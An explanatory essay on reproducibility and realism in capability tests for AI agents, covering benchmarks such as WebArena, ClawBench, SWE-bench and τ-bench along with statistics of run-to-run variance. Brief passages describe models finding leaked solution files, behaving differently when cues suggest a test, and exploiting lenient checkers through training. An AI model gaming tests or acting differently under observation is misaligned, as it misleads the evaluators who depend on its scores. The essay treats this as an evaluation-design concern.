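# Reproducibility and realism in capability tests for AI agents

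## What do "reproducible" and "realistic" mean in a test of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It might search a website, run commands on a computer or fill in a form. A capability test gives an agent a set of tasks and measures how many it can complete. Developers use these tests to compare versions of their models, and governments use them to judge what customers or criminals could do with a model. Test designers usually want a test to be reproducible, so that another team can run it and get the same result. They also want it to be realistic, meaning that it contains the features of the real setting that affect whether an agent succeeds. Some writers call this fidelity. Both "reproducible" and "realistic" cover several separate properties, and a test can have some of them without the others.

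### One order, two shops

*Beyond Browsing* (2024) lists a task in which an agent must change the delivery address on a customer's latest order from an online shop to 77 Massachusetts Ave, Cambridge. The task comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them) that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *WebArena*. They built a replica, a self-hosted copy of a shop, from open-source software and filled it with data from real shops. The agent opens the replica in a browser, finds the order, edits the address and saves it. For tasks that change something on a site, a program then checks the database or the resulting page for the expected content. A script can reset the whole site to its starting state before the next attempt.

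A live environment is a real website, service or institution that the tester doesn't control. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 153 everyday tasks on 144 real websites. To keep the agent from completing these tasks for real, a person first does each one by hand and marks the final browser request, which would place the order or save the change. When the agent sends that request, the testers' software copies and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site. A language model then compares the agent's attempt with the human's and returns a pass or a fail.

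The environment is everything that the agent acts on. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the system or platform in which an agent operates, but in a test it makes sense to count people too, such as a customer who answers questions. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, runs it in the environment, and records and scores the result. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

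The score is usually the share of tasks that the agent passes. With several runs per task, testers have to choose how to combine the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent corrects the address with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For p = 0.8 and three runs, the same agent scores 99% on pass@k and 51% on pass^k.

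### Four properties that people call reproducibility

The copied shop is a deterministic environment, which means that an agent that clicks the same buttons in the same order, from the same starting point, will always see the same pages. Zhou and colleagues write this as a transition function T: S × A → S, where S is the set of states the websites can be in and A is the set of actions, so each pair of state and action leads to exactly one next state.

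Repeatability means that the same team, using the same setup, gets the same result again within a stated error. An identical setup doesn't guarantee that the agent will click the same buttons. For example, an agent working in identical copies of an online shop might correct the address in one run and edit the wrong order in another.

In the strict sense, a result is reproducible if another team can follow the documented method and get the same result within a stated error. A result can be repeatable for one team without being reproducible by others. Suppose one team runs the address task 100 times a week and counts about 70 passes every week. A second team follows the write-up, which doesn't mention that the harness let the agent retry after an error, and counts 50.

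The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, first modelled its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" on those of metrology, the science of measurement. In the first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a result was "replicated" when a new team got it with the original team's materials, and "reproduced" when the new team built its own. The results had to agree only within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, not exactly. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) then swapped the two words to match other sciences, so the meaning of a badge depends on whether a paper earned it before or after the middle of May 2020.

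Standardisation means using the same tasks, conditions and scoring rules for every system. Its purpose is to make scores comparable, so that a difference between two scores reflects the systems and not the test conditions. ClawBench is fairly well standardised because all eight models ran through one harness, with fixed browser settings and a fresh profile each time. But the websites it uses can change overnight, so a team that repeats the test next month may get different scores. Results can also be reproducible without being comparable. If ten developers each tested their own agent in their own harness and published every detail, outsiders could reproduce all ten results without learning which agent is best.

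*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same setup, the gap is evidence about the models, though only under that setup. If each team tuned its own harness, the gap reflects differences between the complete systems, and we can't attribute it to the models alone.

Probably the clearest treatment of reproducibility comes from electrical engineering. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can repair faulty computer models of power plants and identify the short circuits that most threaten a grid. They require a benchmark to release the model files, the simulator version, the scoring code and any seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices so that others can repeat them). This is meant to make the task and the scorer deterministic,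 so that the same recorded actions should always get the same verdict. Because the agent remains probabilistic, they call its result reproducible when repeated independent runs give statistically stable values of the declared measures, even if the transcripts differ.

That definition seems right, but it doesn't specify how many runs are needed for a stable value. They used ten runs. The AI model Haiku 4.5 repaired a model of a solar plant in nine of its ten, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 60% to 98% for its success rate.

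### Where variation enters

A result can change from one run to the next, or from one team to another, because of any of five things.

1. The model's sampling. A language model normally draws each next word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies, outputs still vary because of, for example, the way providers process requests in batches. In a long task one different word can mean a different click, then a different page, and so on to the end of the run.

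2. The hosted model version. Most testers reach a model through a company's servers, and the company can update it between two tests. Different providers may also serve the same model with a different limit on input length, or with its numbers stored at lower precision. Even identical copies of a model can give different outputs under different serving software.

3. The harness. Somebody has to decide what the instructions contain, how much of the earlier steps the model gets to see and what happens when it produces a malformed command. One harness asks the model to try again where another records a failure.

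4. The environment. On a live site the search results, the stock and the layout can all differ between two runs.

5. The grader. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same evidence every time. A language model acting as grader may not.

Designers can often avoid randomness in grading. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, grades 229 of its 231 goals by fixed rules. It raises an error when the checker breaks down, so it never records a technical fault as the agent's failure. Open-ended results are harder to check by rule, which is why even WebArena used a language model to compare some written answers.

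Testers then have to check the model grader against people, and the overall agreement rate can mislead. On ClawBench, the grader agreed with human reviewers on 93% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, however, the grader passed 10, the humans passed 13, and the two disagreed on 23, so there was no run that both passed. Unless one of the published figures is a misprint, the similar scores of 6.5% from the grader and 8.5% from the humans come from entirely different runs.

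Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, since they can be wrong in the same way every time. Such errors undermine internal validity, which requires that the result come from what the test varied and not from a fault in the test. If an agent enters the right address but writes "Avenue" where the checker expects "Ave", the run fails, and another team that repeats it will get the same failure. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers checked every failure on a reduced version of WebArena. They changed a fail to a pass only where the agent had demonstrably met the requirements and the checker had rejected the run because of formatting, an overly strict text match or another documented limitation.

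False passes happen too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. If a tester forgot to reset the copied shop after an earlier run had corrected the address, the next agent would pass even if it did nothing.

### The parts of realism

Real shops change over time. The owner may redesign the account page, or an order that the customer could edit at noon may have shipped by three. A test has drifted when a change in the environment alters its difficulty or its correct answers. Designers can prevent drift by using a snapshot, a stored copy of real content from one date, but then the agent never has to cope with change.

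Chance events, such as a page failing to load or a confirmation email arriving ten minutes late, would occur even in a shop that never changed.

There are also other people, who react to what the agent does. A customer may change her mind halfway through, and in a test of hacking ability, defenders may lock accounts and cut connections. Some reactions are automatic. On ClawBench's live sites, anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites partly for this reason. They named CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), unpredictable content changes, and configuration changes as obstacles to fair comparison over time.

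Real customers also give unclear instructions. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes a task similar to the address example. The simulated customer, Mei Patel, thinks she may have mistyped her address, has a poor memory and wants to check all her orders. Later she asks about a jigsaw. In one recorded failure, the agent corrected the address on the jigsaw order only, although the task required it to check every order. An agent can't make that mistake in the WebArena version, which involves one order and gives the complete address.

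Last, real actions have lasting consequences. A wrong address on a real order sends a parcel to the wrong house, and that mistake is still there when the customer makes the next request. In WebArena, the next reset erases every change to the shop. ClawBench has no lasting consequences either, since the blocked request never reaches the shop. It also excludes tasks that require phone codes or government ID checks, and real payments that could not be safely intercepted. A live test can therefore have realistic page layouts and bot defences but quite unrealistic consequences for mistakes.

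### Looking real and predicting what happens

A result has external validity if it holds in the real conditions that a claim is about. To achieve this, a test needs to copy only the features of the world that affect whether the agent succeeds. Accurate product photographs make a copied shop look convincing, but an agent that reads only the text of the page will do equally well without them. A crude copy that enforces the real shop's rule on shipped orders might predict the agent's success in the real shop much better.

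A feature with no bearing on the task, such as an obviously fake shop name, can still affect the result, because a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. The guidance from the International Network treats such cues as a threat to external validity.

Which features matter also depends on the claim. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled agent test to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wing shapes fairly because both meet the same airflow, though the results may not hold in conditions the engineers didn't test. They answer the objection that artificial environments leave out too much of real life by saying that comparing models requires matched conditions, and that controlled and live tests supply complementary evidence. This is a good answer for someone choosing between two models. It helps less if a shop owner wants to know how many of next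 month's 10,000 address changes will go wrong, because she needs evidence from conditions like her own.

Different users therefore want different things from the tests. A developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one needs comparable scores, and so does a regulator who must treat several companies alike. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance for this kind of testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on the draft, NIST described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

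People who assess danger need to know what would happen outside the test. They care about elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. Elicitation makes tests harder to standardise, since the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. The International Network's guidance therefore recommends identical scoring in every case but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test.

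Ranking models doesn't establish how dangerous they are. If two models score 62 and 58 on a hacking benchmark, a regulator still doesn't know whether either could break into a hospital's network while the hospital's staff tried to stop it. To answer such questions, some evaluators use open-world evaluations, which consist of one or a few long, real-world tasks that people judge mainly by reading what the agent did. Evaluators can also use a high-fidelity exercise, a scheduled event that tests agents under conditions close to real ones. Regulators often need to know both how models rank and how dangerous they are, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility together.

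## Why do reproducibility and realism pull against each other?

A regulator may want one test that ranks models fairly and also predicts what they will do outside the test. Such tests are rare because most steps that make a test easier to repeat also make it less realistic. There are three main reasons: testers have to reset the test environment between runs, automatic scoring needs exact rules that developers can train against, and realistic runs cost more. Each reason has some force, but none is decisive.

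### Resetting the world

To repeat a run exactly, a tester needs the next agent to start from the same state and get the same responses. Real settings change, contain people who react, and keep the consequences of what an agent does. A replica shop like WebArena's avoids these problems because it has no real staff or customers and a script can reset it. In a real shop, once an order has shipped to the wrong address, the second agent can't correct it. A support worker who has already handled an odd request from the first agent may be quicker with the second, or less polite. Lasting consequences conflict most directly with exact repetition, since resetting an environment means removing the consequences of the last run.

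Testers also give up realistic features to keep a comparison fair. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether six small language models would repeat a tool call they had just seen fail. Gumaan produced the mistakes by fixed rules, such as dropping a required argument from a correct call, and gave all six models identical items. Letting each model act and collecting its own mistakes would have been more natural, but larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so the comparison would have mixed up size with difficulty. Gumaan also had to let the models run freely to see how often they repeat failed calls in practice.

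An uncontrolled environment also makes failures harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, a set of search questions that agents answer from the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which gives them a fixed collection of checked documents. On the live web, a tester who sees only the final score can't tell whether an agent failed because it searched badly or because the page it needed was gone.

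All of this makes it impossible to repeat a realistic run exactly. But a reproducible result only has to agree with the original within a stated error, which is possible even if no page appears twice. Suppose 300 customers ask an agent for help this week, another 300 do so next week, and the agent succeeds about 70% of the time. If both groups come from the same mix of people, the two success rates will typically differ by about four percentage points. The effects of an agent's actions can also last within a run and disappear only when the tester resets the shop for a new one. For example, a wrong address can stay wrong for the next twenty requests. Some designers script changes in advance so every agent meets the same ones.

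The argument that realism makes tests harder to reproduce is stronger over longer periods. Customers, page layouts and hackers' methods shift over months, so a live test that can be repeated this week may be impossible to reproduce next year, when a second team would draw its cases from a different population. Rare events, such as a bank's worst outages, are also hard to sample because nobody can collect 300 examples of them.

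### Exact rules and training to the test

Most benchmarks use a program to score results, which requires an exact definition of success. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that if a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also optimise for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This requires a task, an environment and a checker, which are the same components that make up a benchmark. Harbor, a platform for running agent evaluations, is also a training platform. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, because developers can train on very similar tasks.

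Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and five of the checkers accept a shortcut. One of them looks for the new address on the customer's latest order but doesn't check whether the agent has also overwritten the address on every other order. An untrained agent rarely finds these shortcuts. An agent that has trained against similar checkers finds all five, and its score rises by five points, though it's no more useful to a shop owner. Any other team that repeats the test will find the same five-point gain. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar gap in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in open-source software. The software's maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the automatic tests.

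However, reproducible scoring doesn't have to be automatic. Human judges who share a marking scheme may agree closely enough, though they cost more. Optimising for an exact rule also does no harm if the rule covers everything that people care about. Winning at chess, for example, is exactly defined, and a program trained to win does get better at chess. Optimising does harm when the rule differs from the goal, and harder training is more likely to exploit the difference.

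Live environments don't solve this either. The 153 tasks in ClawBench run on real websites, but a developer could still train a model on similar tasks. A developer could also game a real outcome with a fixed measure, such as a seller's star rating. So the conflict here is mainly between realism and exact scoring rules that developers know in advance. A frozen environment makes this conflict worse by letting a model practise in the same world millions of times.

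### Fewer runs for the same money

Kapoor and colleagues report that one agent spent about $20,000 building a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and another spent about $1,000 building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. A hundred runs would cost about $2 million for the compiler and $100,000 for the app. Evaluators therefore tend to run such open-world evaluations only once or a few times, so they can't tell how much of the outcome was luck.

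But much of that cost had little to do with realism. Writing and submitting the app took only about $25. Nearly all the rest went on an agent that checked every five minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had approved it. Kapoor and colleagues think a better setup could have been far cheaper. If a run cost $50, a hundred would cost $5,000, which many evaluators could afford. But Apple's reviewers would probably treat a hundred test apps as spam and might start to block them, so the reviewers' tolerance would limit the number of runs before money did.

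### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the error of a measurement into two parts. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average score that a team would get if it repeated the test forever. Variance measures how widely individual scores spread around that average, and its square root is the standard error. If θ is the agent's true success rate in the real setting, X is its score on the test, and E stands for the average over many repetitions, then

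E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + Var(X)

Mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Freezing an environment usually lowers the variance and raises the bias, and making it more realistic usually does the reverse.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent would handle 60% of address changes correctly in a real shop. A tester can estimate this rate with either of two tests.

| | Frozen suite | Realistic test |
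|---|---|---|
| Average score over many repetitions | 75 | 63 |
| Bias | 15 | 3 |
| Standard error | 2 | 10 |
| Total error (square root of mean squared error) | 15.1 | 10.4 |

The realistic test gives the better estimate, even though a single score could easily come out at 53 or 73. If every run is an independent pass or fail, it takes about 470 frozen-suite runs to get a standard error of 2, and about 23 realistic runs to get a standard error of 10. The two tests would therefore cost the same if a realistic run cost 20 times as much as a frozen-suite run. With ten times the money, the realistic test's total error would fall from 10.4 to 4.4. The frozen suite's total error would stay at about 15, because more runs don't reduce bias.

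The frozen suite is better for ranking models, though. Suppose a second model has a true success rate of 55%, 5 points above the first. The errors in the two scores combine, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, or 2.8 points for the frozen suite and 14.1 for the realistic test. The true gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors on the frozen suite and 0.35 on the realistic test. If the errors follow a bell curve, the frozen suite will rank the better model first about 96% of the time, compared with 64% for the realistic test.

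This only works if the bias is the same for both models, so that it cancels out. Suppose the developer of the weaker model trained it on tasks much like those in the suite, and its bias is 22 points instead of 15. The weaker model now averages 77 on the frozen suite, while the better model averages 75. The tester will get the order wrong about three times in four, and running the suite more times would make that error more likely.

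Testers can estimate a test's standard error by repeating runs, but they can only measure its bias with evidence from the real setting. A team could publish a score of 75%, plus or minus a few points, and be right that repeated runs would score in that range, even though the agent's success rate in the real setting is 60%.

### The same dilemma in social science and biology

The psychologist Joseph McGrath described this problem in *Dilemmatics* (1981), which compared eight ways of studying behaviour, including laboratory experiments, surveys and field studies. As Diesing explains in *How Does Social Science Work?*, McGrath thought that researchers want precise measurements, results that hold for many people, and faithfulness to a real situation, but can't maximise more than one of these at a time. They can compromise on two and do badly on the third, or maximise one and do badly on the other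 two.

Diesing finds similar trade-offs within a single method. A longer postal questionnaire measures each attitude better and lets the researcher control for more factors. But fewer people send it back, and those who do may be unusual. Designers of agent tests face much the same choice between longer tasks and more tasks.

The ecologist Levins made a similar claim about mathematical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He estimated that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made exact predictions about particular situations. Physicists who moved into biology tended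 to give up realism and write general equations with exact solutions. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two quantities would be larger.

Both McGrath and Levins list a third goal, generality, which testers can sometimes give up to keep more of the other two. A shop owner who wants to predict an agent's errors can test it on several hundred of her own customers' requests. Her test will be realistic and fairly precise, and she won't mind that the result may not hold for any other shop. A regulator who has to make general claims about a model can't give up generality so easily.

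Levins's remedy was to study one problem with several models that simplify it differently, and to trust the results they agree on. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he used three quite different models to argue that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. An AI model's lead over its rivals is likewise easier to believe if it appears in a frozen suite, in a test with simulated customers and in a live trial. The tests need different faults, because ten frozen suites that all leave out bot defences would probably agree on the same wrong result.

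As Odenbaugh recounts in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003), the population biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober questioned whether Levins's trade-off is necessary, pointing to cases in which generality, realism and precision can't vary independently. Levins replied that he had been describing how people build models, and that his critics had turned this into a classification of the models themselves. He never meant his three strategies to cover every possibility. The trade-off in agent tests seems to be a practical one too. No theorem rules out a test that is both highly realistic and highly repeatable, but designers have limited money and control over the world, so they usually have to choose.

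### Matched conditions and enough cases

Zhu and colleagues make one of the better arguments that the conflict is only partial. They want to compare models under matched conditions, but this doesn't require the agents to go through identical sequences of events. One method they suggest is to run the agents in pairs on a live site, several times. If both agents visit at the same hour, a slow page or a missing product will usually hurt both.

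In the invented example, the standard error of the gap on the realistic test was 14.1 points. If half the variance of each score came from conditions that the two agents share, pairing would cut the standard error to 10 points. If the share were nine-tenths, it would fall to 4.5 points, slightly less than the true gap of 5. The comparison would still be less certain than with the frozen suite, but it would no longer rely on the suite's large bias being the same for both agents.

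Pairing doesn't help a tester compare today's model with one released next year. When a benchmark changes, Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same models on both the old and new versions. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the maintainers can present the two versions as a linked series. Otherwise they should treat them as separate tests. This works well for a replica that somebody has kept, but the old version of a live website is usually gone, so testers would have to rerun the same few models every month and watch how their scores change.

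Medical schools have faced a similar choice. Examiners can watch students treat whoever comes into the clinic, or they can give every student the same scripted patient, played by an actor, which seems the safer basis for a fair mark. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) found in *Assessing professional competence* that unstandardised assessments can also be reliable if they sample enough cases.

The reason is largely statistical. An exam's reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from lasting differences between students rather than luck. If one case has reliability r, then an exam of n similar cases has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. To take invented numbers again, suppose a scripted case has a reliability of 0.3 and an unscripted one 0.2. To reach 0.8, examiners would need nine or ten scripted cases, or 16 unscripted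 ones. They can therefore use the realistic exam without losing reliability if they add six or seven cases.

This is encouraging for agent testing, but it only partly applies. The formula assumes that luck in one case is unrelated to luck in the next. If a website blocks an agent on every visit, the tester learns little more from 16 visits than from one. Websites also change their defences in response to agents, a problem that doesn't arise when testing medical students on patients. And running 16 cases is reasonable if each takes half an hour, but not if each takes ten days or costs $20,000. Evaluators with short, inexpensive and varied tasks can probably follow the medical schools, but those who want to watch an agent build a compiler can't.

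### Should the real world become deterministic?

Another way to reduce the conflict would be to change real websites instead of the test. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that websites and business services should become deterministic for agents. Both work at Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces. Their paper covers the environments where agents work and learn, not test design, but if real shops followed their advice, a frozen copy of a shop would be much closer to the original.

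Their definition of a deterministic environment allows some change. An agent that repeats a query should get consistent results, though the data may be out of date by up to a declared limit. The results should be ranked by relevance, without random shuffling. The agent should be able to check each result against an independent record, such as the actual stock, and the service should respond within a stated time.

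The main argument is that the environment's errors compound over the steps of a task. If the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through a task of k steps without an error is δ^k. An agent that buys goods for a company might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If the environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each of these six steps, the whole task runs without an error only 53% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is 26%.

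This is a good reason to want accurate services, but a weaker reason to want deterministic ones. Ding and Wang point out that δ measures correctness, not consistency. A shop that shows every visitor the same wrong price is perfectly consistent but has a δ of zero. δ can still be high when a shop varies its responses, as long as nearly all of them are correct. Some of what Ding and Wang want to remove, such as results that change between visits, lowers δ only if it leads the agent to a wrong outcome.

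They also claim that a better environment brings exponential gains, while a more robust model brings linear gains at best. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the agent handles each correct response properly with probability a, the chance of completing the task is (aδ)^k, so improving a raises that chance as much as the same proportional improvement in δ.

Retries weaken the argument further. With r attempts at each step, Ding and Wang's formula becomes [1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k. They promise to retract their position if working agents succeed more than 90% of the time on tasks of eight or more steps, using the kind of interface that major business services now offer. At δ = 0.9 they expect less than 50%, even with generous retries. But their formula gives 0.99^8, or 92%, for two attempts at each of eight steps. Retrying fails when the same error recurs or when the agent can't undo the step,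 as with many payments. The formula can't show how often that happens, so it has to be measured by experiment.

Even if every large marketplace adopted the proposal, much of the conflict would remain. Ding and Wang would apply determinism only to the interfaces that agents use, because personal recommendations help human shoppers and occasional random placement helps new sellers. They also limit their claim to tasks with a verifiable outcome, such as a payment or a delivery. A supplier who bargains, a customer who changes her mind and a defender who cuts off a hacker would be as unpredictable as before, and such behavior is often what matters most for claims about danger.

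Ding and Wang propose an experiment that would replace some of the correct responses in τ-bench's simulated shop with plausible wrong ones, such as a price that is 5% too high. It would use five error rates from zero to 30%, and a fixed seed would determine where the errors fall. If the δ^k formula is right, success on a six-step task should fall from 100% to 12% as the error rate rises to 30%. An agent would have to cope with some of the unreliability of a real shop, and a tester could still repeat the conditions.

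## How repeatable are scores when the environment is held fixed?

Scores change from run to run even when every run has the same starting point. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests from 23 real open-source business systems, such as project-management and finance software. It restores the software to a set state before each attempt and locks the software's version, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts. This keeps the environment the same, but the model, the servers that run it and the speed of the machine it works on can still vary.

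### Ten runs of the same test

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores still vary when the environment is held fixed. They tested three downloadable models, each with two harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. They ran each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

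Within a setup, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. That gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It went from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These are the results for five of the six combinations, as the average score and the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
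|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about one time in three, and by three points or more about one time in six. So a developer who tests the old and new versions once each and sees a two-point improvement has very little evidence that the new version is better.

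Detecting a true difference d between two agents takes about 16s²/d² runs of each agent, where s is the standard deviation of a run's score. This standard approximation gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For s = 1.5, a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36, the same figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give.

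Nine runs of 500 tasks require 4,500 attempts per agent. Using fewer tasks doesn't reduce this total, because each run then averages over fewer results. With 100 equally unpredictable tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, and detecting the same two-point difference would take 45 runs, which is also 4,500 attempts.

These figures come from agents that solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. Variation must shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%. An agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation of much more than one point, so fewer runs are needed to detect a given difference between strong agents on an easy benchmark. But the differences between those agents may also be smaller.

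### Stable averages and unstable tasks

An average score over many tasks can stay fairly steady even when results on individual tasks vary from run to run. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and a mildly rude one, for a total of 32 test points. They ran the same model, GLM-5.1, five times on their own servers. It passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 test points, failed in all five on one, and passed in only some runs on the other 16.

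Yet the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. The index averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model acting as judge. Based on the published counts, the pass rate alone should have a standard deviation of about six points from run to run. Podivilov and colleagues take the steady index as a sign that their small benchmark is stable. That is fair for the index, but someone who wants to know whether the assistant can do a particular job should look at the 16 unstable points.

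In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran a single task 312 times, 52 times for each pairing of three harnesses with two models. The agent receives working code that trains a program to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it has to improve the predictions. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

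Excluding ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the median pairing of model and harness had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. If a tester ran two pairings that share a model three times each and compared the averages, the weaker one would come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling two harnesses apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The scores varied because the agents wrote better code in some runs than in others. Scoring added almost nothing to the variation, since retraining some of the finished programs reproduced their scores to within about 0.0002.

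A single task is a harsh test of repeatability because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also chose the gaps that those run counts are based on after seeing the data, and they warn that the counts aren't general requirements. Still, many companies choose an agent with one job in mind and time for a few trials.

### From one different word to a different result

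Once two runs differ, they tend to keep differing, because the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues found that when DeepSWE-preview ran in the nano-agent harness at the recommended temperature, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most likely token, but this moved the median point of divergence only from token 5 to token 56. In one task, the agent had to change a component called Paginator in Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, later inserted the new code in the wrong place, and failed. The second searched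 the whole directory, found the right place, and passed.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in scores either. The standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and above 1.5 in three of the six combinations. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2, but this may be chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to make scores repeatable may therefore measure a much weaker agent than the one people use, and get scores that vary just as much.

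### Why identical requests get different answers

The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

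*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes differences in a model's answers to the same request to the way servers batch requests. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an agent's next step can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But the paper reports that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers.

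Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

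A model's output can be repeated exactly, at least by a team that runs the model on its own machines with fixed software, but this is of limited use for measuring capability. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task in 70% of ordinary runs. With identical inputs at every step, it would either succeed every time or fail every time on a deterministic server, and a comma in the instructions might determine which. The score would be perfectly repeatable but no better as an estimate of the 70%. Deterministic servers are more useful for finding faults in a harness, because an engineer can replay a failed run exactly.

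### Memory limits, slow servers and silent updates

The memory and processing power available to an agent also affect its score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommendation to no limit. The model scored six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

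When resource limits were strictly enforced, 5.8% of attempts crashed for technical reasons, often because a brief spike in memory use shut down the agent's machine. At three times the recommended resources, only 2.1% crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost four, because the extra memory made new solutions possible. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. This works on a big machine, but a small one runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its own code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

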